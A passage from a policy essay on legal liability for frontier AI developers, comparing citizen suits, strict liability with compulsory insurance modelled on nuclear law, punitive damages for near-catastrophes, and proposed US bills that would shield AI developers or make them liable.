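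But Tennant could sue only because his cattle had died. Nobody had been hurt when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, so a right limited to injured people would not have helped. California's Proposition 65 lets anyone, injured or not, sue over a missing cancer warning after giving prosecutors 60 days to act. The person who sues keeps a quarter of any penalty. This has produced a steady business in settlements, and most of the money goes to lawyers' fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, campaigners or rivals could easily use such a right to harass them.

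A fine paid to the state does nothing for the victim, so opponents' worry that developers would pay twice for one mistake is not a strong objection to compensation. The objection is stronger when a statute awards a fixed sum per violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion under Illinois's biometric data law for scanning the fingerprints of up to 9,500 employees without proper consent. Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit each person to one award. An AI law should instead require compensation for victims' actual losses.

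Juries may also disagree about the same conduct. When patients sued Merck over the painkiller Vioxx, the company won most of the trials but lost others, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of claims. Juries could similarly find a developer's containment reasonable in one state and careless in another. Specific rules and good codes of practice would reduce this problem but not remove it.

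The most serious worry is that engineers may stop writing candid incident reports if victims can obtain every one. American aviation law deals with this by barring claimants from using the accident board's conclusions in a damages case, though they can still use the underlying facts. American courts also generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. An AI law could protect investigators' conclusions in the same way, but it should not protect the logs, which may be the only evidence a victim has.

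### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Nuclear law avoids many of these arguments by making the operator liable without proof of fault. The same section 47 that bars claims under Britain's general duties preserves the right to compensation under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. If radiation from a plant injures someone, the operator must pay compensation, up to a limit that is rising to €1.2 billion, and must hold insurance or other funds to cover it. Victims cannot sue the companies that built the plant or supplied its parts, so they do not have to work out whose mistake caused the accident.

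The United States set up a similar system with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant now needs $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, for a total pool of about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any losses above that.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this for AI. Only frontier developers would be liable for events that caused, or could easily have caused, a catastrophe, and their liability would be strict but limited. They would have to carry insurance for that liability. Insurers would have a reason to check developers' precautions, and a shared insurance pool would give each developer a reason to worry about careless rivals.

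It is less clear that AI law should copy the nuclear rule that only one company is liable. A nuclear plant has one operator, who controls almost everything that happens there. An AI model may have millions of users, and some of the companies that connect it to dangerous equipment will be careless. Making the developer alone liable would remove those companies' financial reason to take care.

The size of the insurance pool also matters. In the earlier example, a $100 million safeguard reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Under strict liability, the safeguard pays for itself only if the developer and its insurers stand to lose more than $100 billion. If the pool were the size of the nuclear one, the safeguard would save them only $16 million a year on average. Compulsory insurance would therefore improve the developer's incentive to prevent accidents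 costing a few billion dollars, but not the worst ones.

Japan's experience at Fukushima suggests that the government may have to finance compensation that a company can't cover. Japanese law made the plant's operator liable without limit and required ¥120 billion of financial cover. Compensation after the 2011 accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the government has had to finance most of it.

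*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a developer's conduct causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused. Suppose a careless release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident. Because the smaller accident would happen only one time in ten, the court would have to award about $1 billion in punitive damages after it to cover that expected loss.

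This use of punitive damages is a clever way to deal with developers that cannot pay for a catastrophe, but it would be hard to apply. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 100 times as much. Courts can sometimes consider the harm that might have happened, which would help justify the higher ratio. The larger difficulty is estimating the 1 in 10,000 figure, because an error by a factor of ten would change the award by about $900 million or more. A regulator with technical staff could make that estimate more consistently than a series of juries.

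Insurers would face the same uncertainty, as nuclear insurers did in 1957. They offered only $60 million of cover, and the government promised another $500 million above it. Operators took over the government's share as the industry grew. Legislators could start the same way with AI, by requiring a modest policy and adding a government layer that developers pay for. They could also borrow a rule from British employers' insurance. HSE explains that the insurer must pay the victim in full and may then try to recover the money from an employer that failed in its duties. Under such a rule, a victim would still be compensated even if the AI developer had broken the terms of its policy.

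### Proposals to shield developers

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI and a client is harmed. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how the model works and where it fails, and the protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court.

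Lummis's bill at least requires developers to disclose information about their models in return for protection from some lawsuits. A doctor can judge a tool better if she knows its error rate, and she is often well placed to catch its mistakes. But she cannot test a model as its developer can, and publishing a known weakness is no substitute for fixing it.

Vaccine law offers a fairer model. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, Congress in 1986 barred most claims against the rest but also created a fund to compensate injured patients without proof of fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The RISE Act contained nothing similar, so a patient harmed because her doctor reasonably relied on a faulty model might have had nobody to claim from.
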